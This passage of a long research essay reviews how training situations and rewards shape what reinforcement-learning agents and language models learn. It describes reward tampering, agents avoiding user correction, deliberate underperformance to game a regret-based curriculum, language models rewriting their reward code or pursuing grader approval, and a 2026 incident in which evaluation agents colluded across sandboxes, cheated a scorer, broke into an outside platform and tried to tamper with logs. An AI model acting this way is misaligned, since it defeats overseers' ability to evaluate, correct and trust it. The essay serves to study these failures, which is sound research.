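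How the agent treats the user depends on how it plans for its own future. Suppose it foresees that it will start gathering diamonds once the user corrects it. That outcome scores badly under its current reward function, so it avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and keeps gathering rocks. It no longer inflates its reward, but it resists correction. If the agent instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended after passing the user. Everitt and colleagues don't call either design better in general, since the one that resists correction also protects the reward function from accidents.

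The guarantee for the correctable agent holds only if the reward function scores states of the world and not its own settings, and nothing else in the world reacts to the function. If other agents could read it, for example, the agent might rewrite it to look cooperative.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the right reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under similar conditions, such an agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That is mostly welcome, although it could include forcibly interrogating the user.

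None of this removes the incentive to tamper with inputs. In a second version of the grid, the program counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. The camera shows four tiles at a time, so the agent's best plan is to cover all four with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't help, because the tampering leaves that function unchanged and it scores the doctored view highly. The agent steers by the same camera, so blinding itself has a drawback, but that drawback disappears if the reward program has its own camera.

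A reward program could check the agent's entire history and reward only the right sequence of moves, but anyone able to write that program could have programmed the moves directly. It is more promising to score the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of the picture. A good predictive model would keep track of the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off again. But the reward program must then read those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are patterns of activity in a neural network.

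### The case for circumstances

Arranging situations seems to avoid these problems. A teacher who makes grabbing lead to a detour, as at the fork, doesn't have to send any message about sharing, because the extra walk is the lesson. The learner has no "sharing" score to rewrite and no user whose corrections it would want to avoid, and it can't shorten the walk by flattering anyone. Similarly, a meerkat pup that lets its scorpion escape stays hungry even if it believes its technique was good.

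Because the teacher doesn't change the reward function, the function can also be simple and permanent. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this approach, pairing sparse rewards for a "fundamental drive" with surroundings that help guide which skills emerge. If the reward function never needs updating, nobody has to build an update channel that the agent could corrupt.

Circumstances matter to the learner only because of the reward, so arranging them does not remove the incentive to tamper with it. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has nothing to gain by altering its reward function if that function already gives the maximum in every state. But such an agent cannot be taught by arranging routes, because no detour would be unpleasant to it. If the reward varies enough to make a detour unpleasant, a learner able to set its own reward would gain by changing it, and would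 reward itself for walking the detour.

Even hunger can stop guiding a learner that can reach its reward directly. Everitt and colleagues recall experiments from 1954 in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats soon pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep, though they needed food as much as a meerkat pup does. The pups are safe from this because they have no electrode, not because of how the adults teach them.

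Language models placed in arranged situations often receive a separate reward signal too. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the common case of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. The scorer rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Even if a designer chooses the sandbox's files, tools and companions carefully, the agent may still learn from a crude reward that it might be able to tamper with.

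### Undoing the arrangement

A learner can also leave the reward alone and remove the obstacle. At the fork, sharing is worth 10, and grabbing would be worth 20 without the detour. If dismantling the detour takes k unpaid steps, the whole plan is worth

20 × 0.9ᵏ

Demolition leaves the learner better off than sharing if it takes six steps, which leaves 10.6, but not if it takes seven, which leaves 9.6. A more patient learner, with a discount of 0.99 per step, would find up to 68 steps worthwhile. This is a problem for the teacher because the detour deters only patient learners, and every learner patient enough to be deterred by the two-step detour would also gain by removing it if removal took a single step.

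Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't help here, because that function already favours a world without the detour. In a causal influence diagram, the learner's decision affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the reward, and an agent uses this same path whenever it does its job. A designer can remove an agent's reasons to alter its reward function because ordinary tasks don't require altering it, but removing all its reasons to alter its surroundings would also prevent it from doing ordinary tasks such as carrying garbage to a bin.

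I would be wrong to treat the two kinds of tampering as equal, though, and the difference favours situations.

A learner that rewrites its reward function can gain as much as the largest number the program can hold. Removing the detour gains it at most 20, the value of its best plan before the teacher intervened, so a teacher who knows the original world can estimate how hard the detour must be to remove. The estimate fails if the learner finds a quicker way to remove it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting a reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, and the same doubt applies to walls and locked doors.

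### Steering what comes next

If the teacher chooses situations by watching the learner, the learner can corrupt the lesson through its behavior alone. Adult meerkats use pups' begging calls to decide whether to disable the scorpions they give them, so a pup that kept its infant call would presumably keep receiving disabled ones.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines the same problem in machines. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the situations a learner meets, caused by the learner's own predictions or behaviour. The paper's main example is a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by learning what its users like or by changing them until they are easier to predict. The second method doesn't tamper with the score, which still measures accuracy correctly.

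An incentive of this kind is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. A curriculum that chooses situations by regret (the reward a learner missed) could create such an incentive. Suppose a learner can earn up to 10 on one street and up to 4 on another, and the curriculum sends it wherever its regret is larger, alternating when there is a tie. If the learner does its best on both, it averages 7. If it deliberately earns only 8 on the first street, its regret there is 2, so the curriculum keeps sending it back and it averages 8.

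A learner that plans across visits would do this, but one that treats each visit separately would not, because holding back lowers its reward by 2 on that visit. Changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can therefore reveal the incentive, even if the task and the reward stay the same. Keeping such incentives hidden is still useful because it lets designers discourage whole classes of strategy, such as those that manipulate people's preferences, without foreseeing each one. But a recommender that leaves its users alone only because of its training setup has not learned to respect them, and it could stop leaving them alone under a new setup.

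### Learners that recognise a lesson

Language models pose a further problem because their training data describes training and testing, so they may recognise both. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were easy to game, beginning with ones that could be gamed by flattery. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the code that computed their reward, which none of the earlier tasks had taught them to do.

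A model can also seek reward less visibly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees it could cheat on a coding task by writing in the expected answers, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and does the work properly. Someone who had planted the temptation to teach honesty would see the behaviour they wanted and reward it.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to stage conflicts between what a grader wanted and what users wanted. One model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that. Another thought the stated grader preference was a trap. The models' choices in these conflicts were therefore a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere.

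That is why the researchers relied on invented documents, about 4,600 for each fictional preference. Besides the test of promise-keeping, they measured trivial coding habits, such as whether a model builds a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and another copy learned the opposite. Their measure, in its simplest form, is

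(rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate when users like them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The two preferences had to conflict because, in early attempts with only one preference, models inferred that if one party liked comprehensions, the others probably did too.

They applied this to four versions of o3 from successive points in its reinforcement learning, training 36 copies of each to cover three coding habits and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often, while preferences among the other three authorities changed much less. The increase was clear in short programming problems and in the promise-keeping task, but results were mixed in two of the other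 evaluations. In a second honesty test, where a model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, the late version's behavior again depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the models' ways of cheating, so the training had apparently taught something broader than a few tricks.

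Reading a model's reasoning would not have been enough to detect this. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but reasoned openly about the grader in only 30 to 32 percent.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. When vigji looked for the effect in Olmo 3, it did not appear. This is only a weak reason not to generalize, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work on it. No one trained a comparison version of o3 with the same rewards but different situations, so better-chosen situations might have prevented the change.

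### Why variety may not be enough

The usual advice is to vary the situations. Each new level or new position for the coin is another chance for a proxy goal to lead to different behavior than the intended goal would.

No choice of level can make a model that pursues the right goal outscore one that pursues the grader's approval, because the grader determines the reward in every level. If the grader is accurate, the two models score the same, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then has no way to penalise the one that pursues approval. If the grader makes a mistake, that model scores higher.

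Variety may make matters worse. Apollo Research and collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have a framework for measuring training pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a model has a fixed budget of 1,000 rounds of practice. If those rounds are split evenly over 10 kinds of task, each task-specific skill gets 100. If they are split over 1,000 kinds, each skill gets one. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, so that skill gets up to 1,000 rounds in both cases.

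A general value such as honesty could benefit from variety in the same way, so varied safety training may still be worthwhile. But if the prediction is right, variety alone may not select the intended value from among the strategies that generalize. The result would then depend heavily on which of those strategies the model already uses when training begins.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this dependence precise with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Training changes a trait's average level according to how the trait varies together with reward, even if the reward function never mentions the trait. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, that covariance is

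p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the share of attempts that have it. If reward-seeking raises the average reward by 0.2 and appears in half of all attempts, the result is 0.05. If it appears in one attempt in a thousand, the result is about 0.0002, or 250 times smaller. If it never appears, the result is zero. In simulated training with a trait that was correlated with good answers but absent from the reward function, the equation followed the trait's rise closely, and a trait that no attempt displayed could not spread.

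Keeping reward-seeking rare at the outset should therefore slow it down, but in the toy model of *Physics of RL* this only raises the amount of variety needed for reward-seeking to take over. The relationship between initial rarity and the variety needed is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. A model would be safe only if it never thought about its grader, which is unlikely for a language model that has read about graders.

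### The OpenAI evaluation incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

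According to METR's report, about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the report's opening as beSpacific (2026) reposted it. The investigators said OpenAI's redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They were reconstructing an incident, so they had no comparison group of agents working under a different scorer or in different surroundings.

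Even so, their account includes both kinds of tampering. The separation between sandboxes was part of the arranged situation, and the agents got around it. The scorer and the logs were part of the process that judged the agents, and they tried to corrupt that process too. If METR is right about the motive, the agents got around the separation largely to learn about the score.

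## Same reward, different situations: experiments with simulated agents

Researchers working with small simulated agents can make the comparisons that the investigators of the OpenAI incident lacked. They keep the reward function the same, train agents in different situations, and test them all in situations new to all of them. If the agents pursue different things, the cause must be the training situations or chance, and repeated runs can largely rule out chance.

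### The coin at the end of the level

The video game agent that ran right comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles vary widely, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

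Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also miss the coin, but its failure wouldn't show what its goal was. The reward function wasn't at fault either, since it would have rewarded reaching the coin anywhere. Unlike the simulated cyclist, the CoinRun agents scored badly on the same reward function they were trained on.

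The researchers then trained more agents with the same reward function, but put the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomising just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomising more reduced it further.

The size of the failure is hard to measure because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

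The amount of variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of each level could handle coins anywhere. A simulated mouse that looked for cheese in a maze needed more variety. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. The researchers scattered the cheese over larger and larger regions around the corner, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

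In another maze, the proxy goal was a means to the intended one. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

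*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma. If an agent's training situations cannot distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the different goal in other situations. This is only a possibility because the training situations fit both goals, so which one the agent learns depends on something about the learner.

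Agents that use tools can learn proxies in the same way. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and mathematics problems, which needed code. The factual questions always came with the same pair of formatting tags. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web.

### Searching for revealing levels

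Moving the coin is easy once someone has noticed that the coin and the wall always appear together. A teacher who hasn't noticed needs some way to search for levels that would expose the problem. One way uses regret, the reward a learner missed. In symbols, the regret of a policy π on a level ℓ is

G(π; ℓ) = max V(π′; ℓ) − V(π; ℓ)

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′.

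Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and the cheese is worth 1, ignoring discounting. If the cheese is in the corner, the mouse gets 1 and its regret is 0. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse gets 0 but could have got 1, so its regret is 1. If walls completely surround the cheese, no policy can reach it, so regret is 0 again. High regret therefore identifies levels that the learner fails but could have passed.

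Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a training method around this. In unsupervised environment design, a person supplies a world with some features left blank, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and an algorithm fills them in. Filling them in at random, which is called domain randomization, seldom produces anything as structured as a maze. Filling them in to make the learner's reward as low as possible produces goals that nobody can reach. Their method, PAIRED, aims for high regret and trains three programs together:

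1. A level designer builds a level.
2. The learner, called the protagonist, and a second agent, called the antagonist, each play it several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The designer and the antagonist adjust to raise this estimate, and the protagonist adjusts to lower it.

The designer gets no reward for an impossible level, because both players fail, or for an easy level that the protagonist has already mastered. It therefore has to keep finding levels that are slightly too hard for the protagonist, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to write one.

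Two later methods don't use the antagonist. Prioritized level replay generates random levels, estimates the learner's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates. The learner trains on the stored levels, and the method updates the estimates as the learner improves. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret, so it can reach levels that random generation would rarely produce.

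Researchers developed these search methods to produce more capable agents. A highly capable agent with the wrong goal is arguably worse than a less capable one, so it matters whether the methods also correct goals.

### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. In the mouse example, a level is non-distinguishing when the cheese is in the corner and usually distinguishing when it is elsewhere.

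Suppose that a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of the levels met after training are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. Suppose also that total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1. Real training stops before it reaches perfection, so assume it may find any policy within ε of the best one.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If α ≤ ε, then at least one policy that training might find is perfect for the proxy goal after training but falls more than βC short on the true goal. A policy that ignores the true goal in distinguishing levels loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, that loss is too small for training to rule the policy out. But if every level after training is distinguishing (β = 1) and C is 0.9, the same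 policy loses more than 0.9.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises regret on the worst mix of levels that an adversary can choose. Any policy within ε of the best one by this standard satisfies

V(π; later levels) ≥ max V(π′; later levels) − ε

whatever the later mix of levels is. In their basic setting the policy can see the whole level, so some policy has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that one has regret of at most ε on every mix, including the later one. The argument never mentions the proxy goal, so the teacher doesn't have to know what it is. The guarantee weakens if the learner sees only part of the level or if the adversary is imperfect.

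Both theorems are about what training could find. The first doesn't prove that ordinary training will produce the bad policy, and the second doesn't prove that any existing algorithm reaches the standard.

To test this in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small worlds. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the maze with keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For comparison, they also trained agents on only distinguishing levels and on none. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

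Agents trained on randomly drawn levels needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in the dish maze. Below those shares, they pursued the proxy goal. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent, and some worked at even lower shares, because they found the rare distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

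The strongest combination was ACCEL with a program that solved each level to calculate its exact maximum reward. It succeeded in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. When there were no distinguishing levels to start from, the standard methods failed because their edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese away from the corner succeeded even then.

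These results depend on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. The teacher must be able to build distinguishing levels and train in them, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Both are easy to satisfy for a mouse in a grid. The first is harder to satisfy if we want to know what a learner does when nothing is scoring it, because a training level has a scorer by definition.

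The second assumption has a less obvious consequence. The search computes regret from the reward function, so if the reward is wrong in some rare type of level, a learner with the right goal will appear to have high regret there. The search would then collect those levels, and training on them would remove the right goal from the learner.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Outside small mazes, nobody can compute the best possible reward on each level, so practical methods estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest reward that any attempt on the level had achieved. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was too low on the distinguishing levels, which have few chests, because a learner rarely opens them all by chance. The estimated regret was therefore also too low, so the search passed over levels it should have kept, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training.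 ACCEL's extra flexibility seems to have hurt, because it let the search follow the faulty estimates further.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, had already found a similar problem in a simulated robot navigation task. They sorted 2,500 levels by how often a trained agent solved them and compared this with two common estimates of regret. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels that the agent could solve sometimes. The methods often sent the agent back to levels it had already mastered. Their replacement scores a level by

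p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. This "learnability" is highest at p = 0.5 and is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. Agents trained on high-learnability levels beat those trained with existing regret-based methods in four test domains, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the score.

However, learnability may suit skills better than goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner has a success rate near zero when the cheese is elsewhere, unless it meets the cheese on the way. The levels where it fails have the highest regret but almost no learnability, so a search for learnability would tend to skip them, even though they could correct the mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

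Another response is to improve the regret estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new estimate that better identifies challenging levels, and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback as it builds. Together these outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. The experiments measured general performance, so it is not yet clear whether the gain extends to the goals agents learn.

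### Order and history

These methods mostly choose which levels a learner meets, whereas curriculum reinforcement learning also deals with when it meets them. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent that learns by REINFORCE chooses a number. It loses reward for effort, which grows as the number moves away from zero, and gains reward for landing near a target.

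If the agent gets some reward for closeness even when it is far from the target, it improves steadily and a curriculum makes little difference. If only near misses earn any reward, learning can become extremely slow. In the simplest case, with no penalty for effort, doubling the starting distance from three target-widths to six makes learning take roughly 100,000 times as long.

Penalizing effort adds a second problem. The agent can now settle either at the target or near zero, where it has effectively quit. The reward function is the same in both cases, and an agent that starts near zero can stay there indefinitely even though the target gives more reward. Good curricula begin with conditions that make the target effectively wide, so that quitting is no longer stable, and narrow it once the agent has moved far enough. If the target narrows too soon, the agent stays stuck near zero. Vastola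 and colleagues mainly did this by changing how much the agent explored, and also considered changing how much its tasks varied. Their agent takes one action per round and has no model of its world, so the result shows how a curriculum can determine which outcome the agent reaches, but not how often this happens in larger learners.

In more complicated games, a poor order can be worse than a random one. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) rearranged the six segments of the game's first level. Agents won 94.7 percent of games with the original order, 48.5 percent with the reverse order, and 89.0 percent on average with random orders. Four of the ten runs with the reverse order ended with win rates below 10 percent. These figures measure skill, since every agent was trying to finish the level.

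In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the order and history of training affect an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them in a second stage with a different goal object. Finally, they tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using every possible pair from a set of 24. Some of these objects had a colour or shape the agent had never seen.

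Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new goal's other feature less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a score and an object's score depends on those of its features. In a simplified version, training raises the goal object's score to a fixed level, say 4, by adding equally to its two features:

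| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After the first stage in the second row, a red diamond already scores 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more points, and half of those go to red. The agent then scores a red diamond at 4 and a red cross at 5, so it still prefers its old goal to the new one. In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others.

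The example exaggerates the effect of order. When Brown and Young fitted a version of the model that ignored order, it predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full model. They also changed which object earned the reward between stages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of situations. It does show that two agents with the same final reward function can have different preferences because of what they did earlier.

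The learner's own biases also matter. These agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a simulated mouse trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. If two features always appear together in training, the teacher can't be sure which one the learner will follow.

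### Scarcity and companions

Other agents are also part of a learner's situation. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), pairs of agents collected apples in a game called Gathering. Each apple was worth 1 point and reappeared after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. A hit earned no points, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while.

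The researchers changed the dynamics by varying how quickly apples came back and how long an agent was removed after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. Removing a rival let an agent have the apples to itself, which was worth the trouble only if there weren't enough for two.

As at the fork, the effect depended on patience. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents left each other alone. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, apparently because aiming the beam is harder to learn than picking up apples. In a second game, where two wolves hunt together, larger networks led to more cooperation, because cooperating was the harder skill in that game.

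Every agent may have had only the goal of collecting apples and learned whichever way of getting them worked, so scarcity did not necessarily teach the agents to be hostile. Leibo and colleagues had agents from harsh and mild worlds play one another under various conditions. When this produced a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. So the two kinds of training had produced policies that still differed when the agents shared a world. The researchers compare this kind of learning to habit and leave deliberate cooperation aside.

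Scarcity doesn't always have the same effect. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to five simulated agents that needed energy to survive, and the results were mixed. In the cooperative setting, two of the agents became more efficient, possibly because a shorter list of jobs made the good ones easier to find. The experiment measured efficiency and survival, so it doesn't contradict the finding about aggression.

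More recent studies have varied the agents' opponents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. One group played half its games against other learners and half against simple programs with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it faced, and learned to cooperate. A second group played only other learners and ended up defecting, although it also lacked the preliminary training that some of the other agents had. A third group faced the same mixture of opponents as the first but was told which opponent it faced, and it also defected.

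The cooperation comes from mutual extortion. Agents that have to work out who they are playing learn to adapt during a game, and another player can extort an adaptable agent by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that have both learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues confirmed these steps one at a time, by training an agent to exploit an adaptable one and then pairing two such exploiters. The companions produced cooperation, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents cared about each other's rewards.

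*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the effect of an agent's past companions from that of its present ones. Agents move around a ring of 64 patches. Producers make a resource that everyone uses, free riders use it without making any, and crowding harms everyone. The researchers measured how tightly producers clustered, with random placement scoring about 1. All producers were tested among randomly moving free riders. Those that had trained with free riders of this kind scored 24.7, while those that had trained with free riders who were also learning scored 11.0. Both groups had the same payoffs, so the difference came from their training.

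Clustering left the agents worse off as a group because the extra crowding outweighed the gains. Zhang and Zhao recovered much of the loss by changing the reward to penalize each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others. In this case, the companions shaped what the agents learned, but changing the reward was an effective way to correct it.

### Whether these agents want anything

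Calling "run right" a goal assumes that the agent is pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues tested this assumption in a small grid by comparing whether an agent's path was better explained by seeking a particular square or by following a fixed rule for moving. They assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and a probability of 0.07 to one that got stuck after starting from a new place.

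The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward, and the two had learned different proxies. The second part predicted high reward at the end wall, and it made no noticeable difference whether a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although predicted reward was highest just before the wall. A value, as defined here, has to guide behaviour, so the agent's value would be "run right", even though its own reward predictions didn't support it.

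Brown and Young offer better evidence of something like preferences. For each agent, they gave every object one score based on some of the agent's choices, then used the scores to predict the rest. In 89.73 percent of pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, even though the agent had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. But they used only one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training history.

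In all this work, the situations determined which goal the agents learned, but only from among goals compatible with the reward. The corner, the cheese and the dish could each become a goal because going there earned reward in training. No arrangement of levels made a mouse avoid cheese that it could easily reach, and the theorems on dynamics suggest that this would be hard to do without making the cheese lead somewhere worse.

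More complex learners start with more ideas and motives for the situation to select from. A language model begins reinforcement learning with ideas about honesty, approval and grading, and a child begins with hunger and attachments. Any of these might fit the reward as well as the intended goal does, and a designer may not be able to build levels that tell them all apart. A learner that recognises such a level as a test can also pass it for that reason alone, but none of these experiments included a learner that recognised it was being taught.

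## What remains when the teacher leaves: models of internalization

In most of these experiments, the agents had stopped learning by the time the researchers tested them. Children keep learning after their parents leave the room, and they can unlearn good manners much as they learned them. Two computational models deal with this kind of learner. One gives the learner a copy of its teacher's reward, and the other relies on a long memory.

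### A caregiver's reward, carried inside

Behaviour that depends on praise tends to fade when the praise stops. The learning rule given earlier doesn't explain this, because a reward of zero leaves the learner as it was. But many learning programs compare each reward with the one they had come to expect, b, and learn from the difference:

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Suppose a child gets praise worth 1 for putting a toy away and comes to expect it. After the caregiver leaves, putting a toy away brings 0. That is 1 less than the child expects, so each toy the child puts away makes the child less likely to put away the next.

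Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that the learner builds a substitute for the caregiver while the caregiver is still there. The caregiver's responses reward the learner and also train a second part of the learner, the internal social reward model, to predict what reward the caregiver would give. When the caregiver is absent, this prediction replaces the missing reward. In the example, the child now gives itself a reward of about 1 for putting the toy away, which matches what it expected, so the habit stays.

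A simulation tested this with agents on a five-by-five grid. After 6,000 episodes, agents without the internal model unlearned what the caregiver had taught them, and agents with it did not.

A simpler way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the learner so that it stops learning, but then it cannot adapt to anything new. To test adaptation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave five blocks to agents that had learned with one, and compared them with frozen agents and with agents that had access to the true social reward. The internal model let agents generalize to the new task because they could keep practising against their own estimate of what the caregiver would have approved. By the definition used here, these agents had acquired a value, since it guided them in a situation the caregiver had not arranged.

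This is the best case for using reward to instill lasting values. The caregiver changed only the reward. The mechanism also avoids the problem at the fork, because a learner that now gives itself the bonus will keep sharing after the teacher stops giving it.

However, the quality of the internal model is limited by the lessons that trained it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agents hacked it, earning high internal reward without doing what the caregiver had wanted. A model trained on few cases gives unreliable estimates of reward for the rest, and a learner that maximises those estimates will drift towards the ones that are too high, which nobody corrects once the caregiver has gone.

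Teaching agents to help others exposed another failure. The internal model learned the prosocial behaviour, which involved moving boulders, but it could treat moving boulders as an end in itself. The agent that hoarded keys it could not use had made the same kind of mistake, although its reward came directly from the game. An internal reward preserves whatever goal the agent learned, even if that goal is only a proxy for the intended one.

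Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their mechanism with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of different answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is normally a separate program that developers don't release with the language model, whereas the learner in the simulations keeps its reward model.

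Some language models do learn from rewards they generate themselves, though for mathematics and without any caregiver. One method samples many answers to a problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. If 60 percent of a model's answers agree, this pushes it towards giving that answer every time, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found that performance rose and then collapsed under all of them, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse. The timing depended more on the initial model than on engineering choices. These rewards come from a model's confidence and not from a record of anyone's approval, so the parallel with an internalized caregiver is loose, but in both cases the learner has nothing outside itself to check the reward against.

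### The gamble that suits one copy and ruins the family

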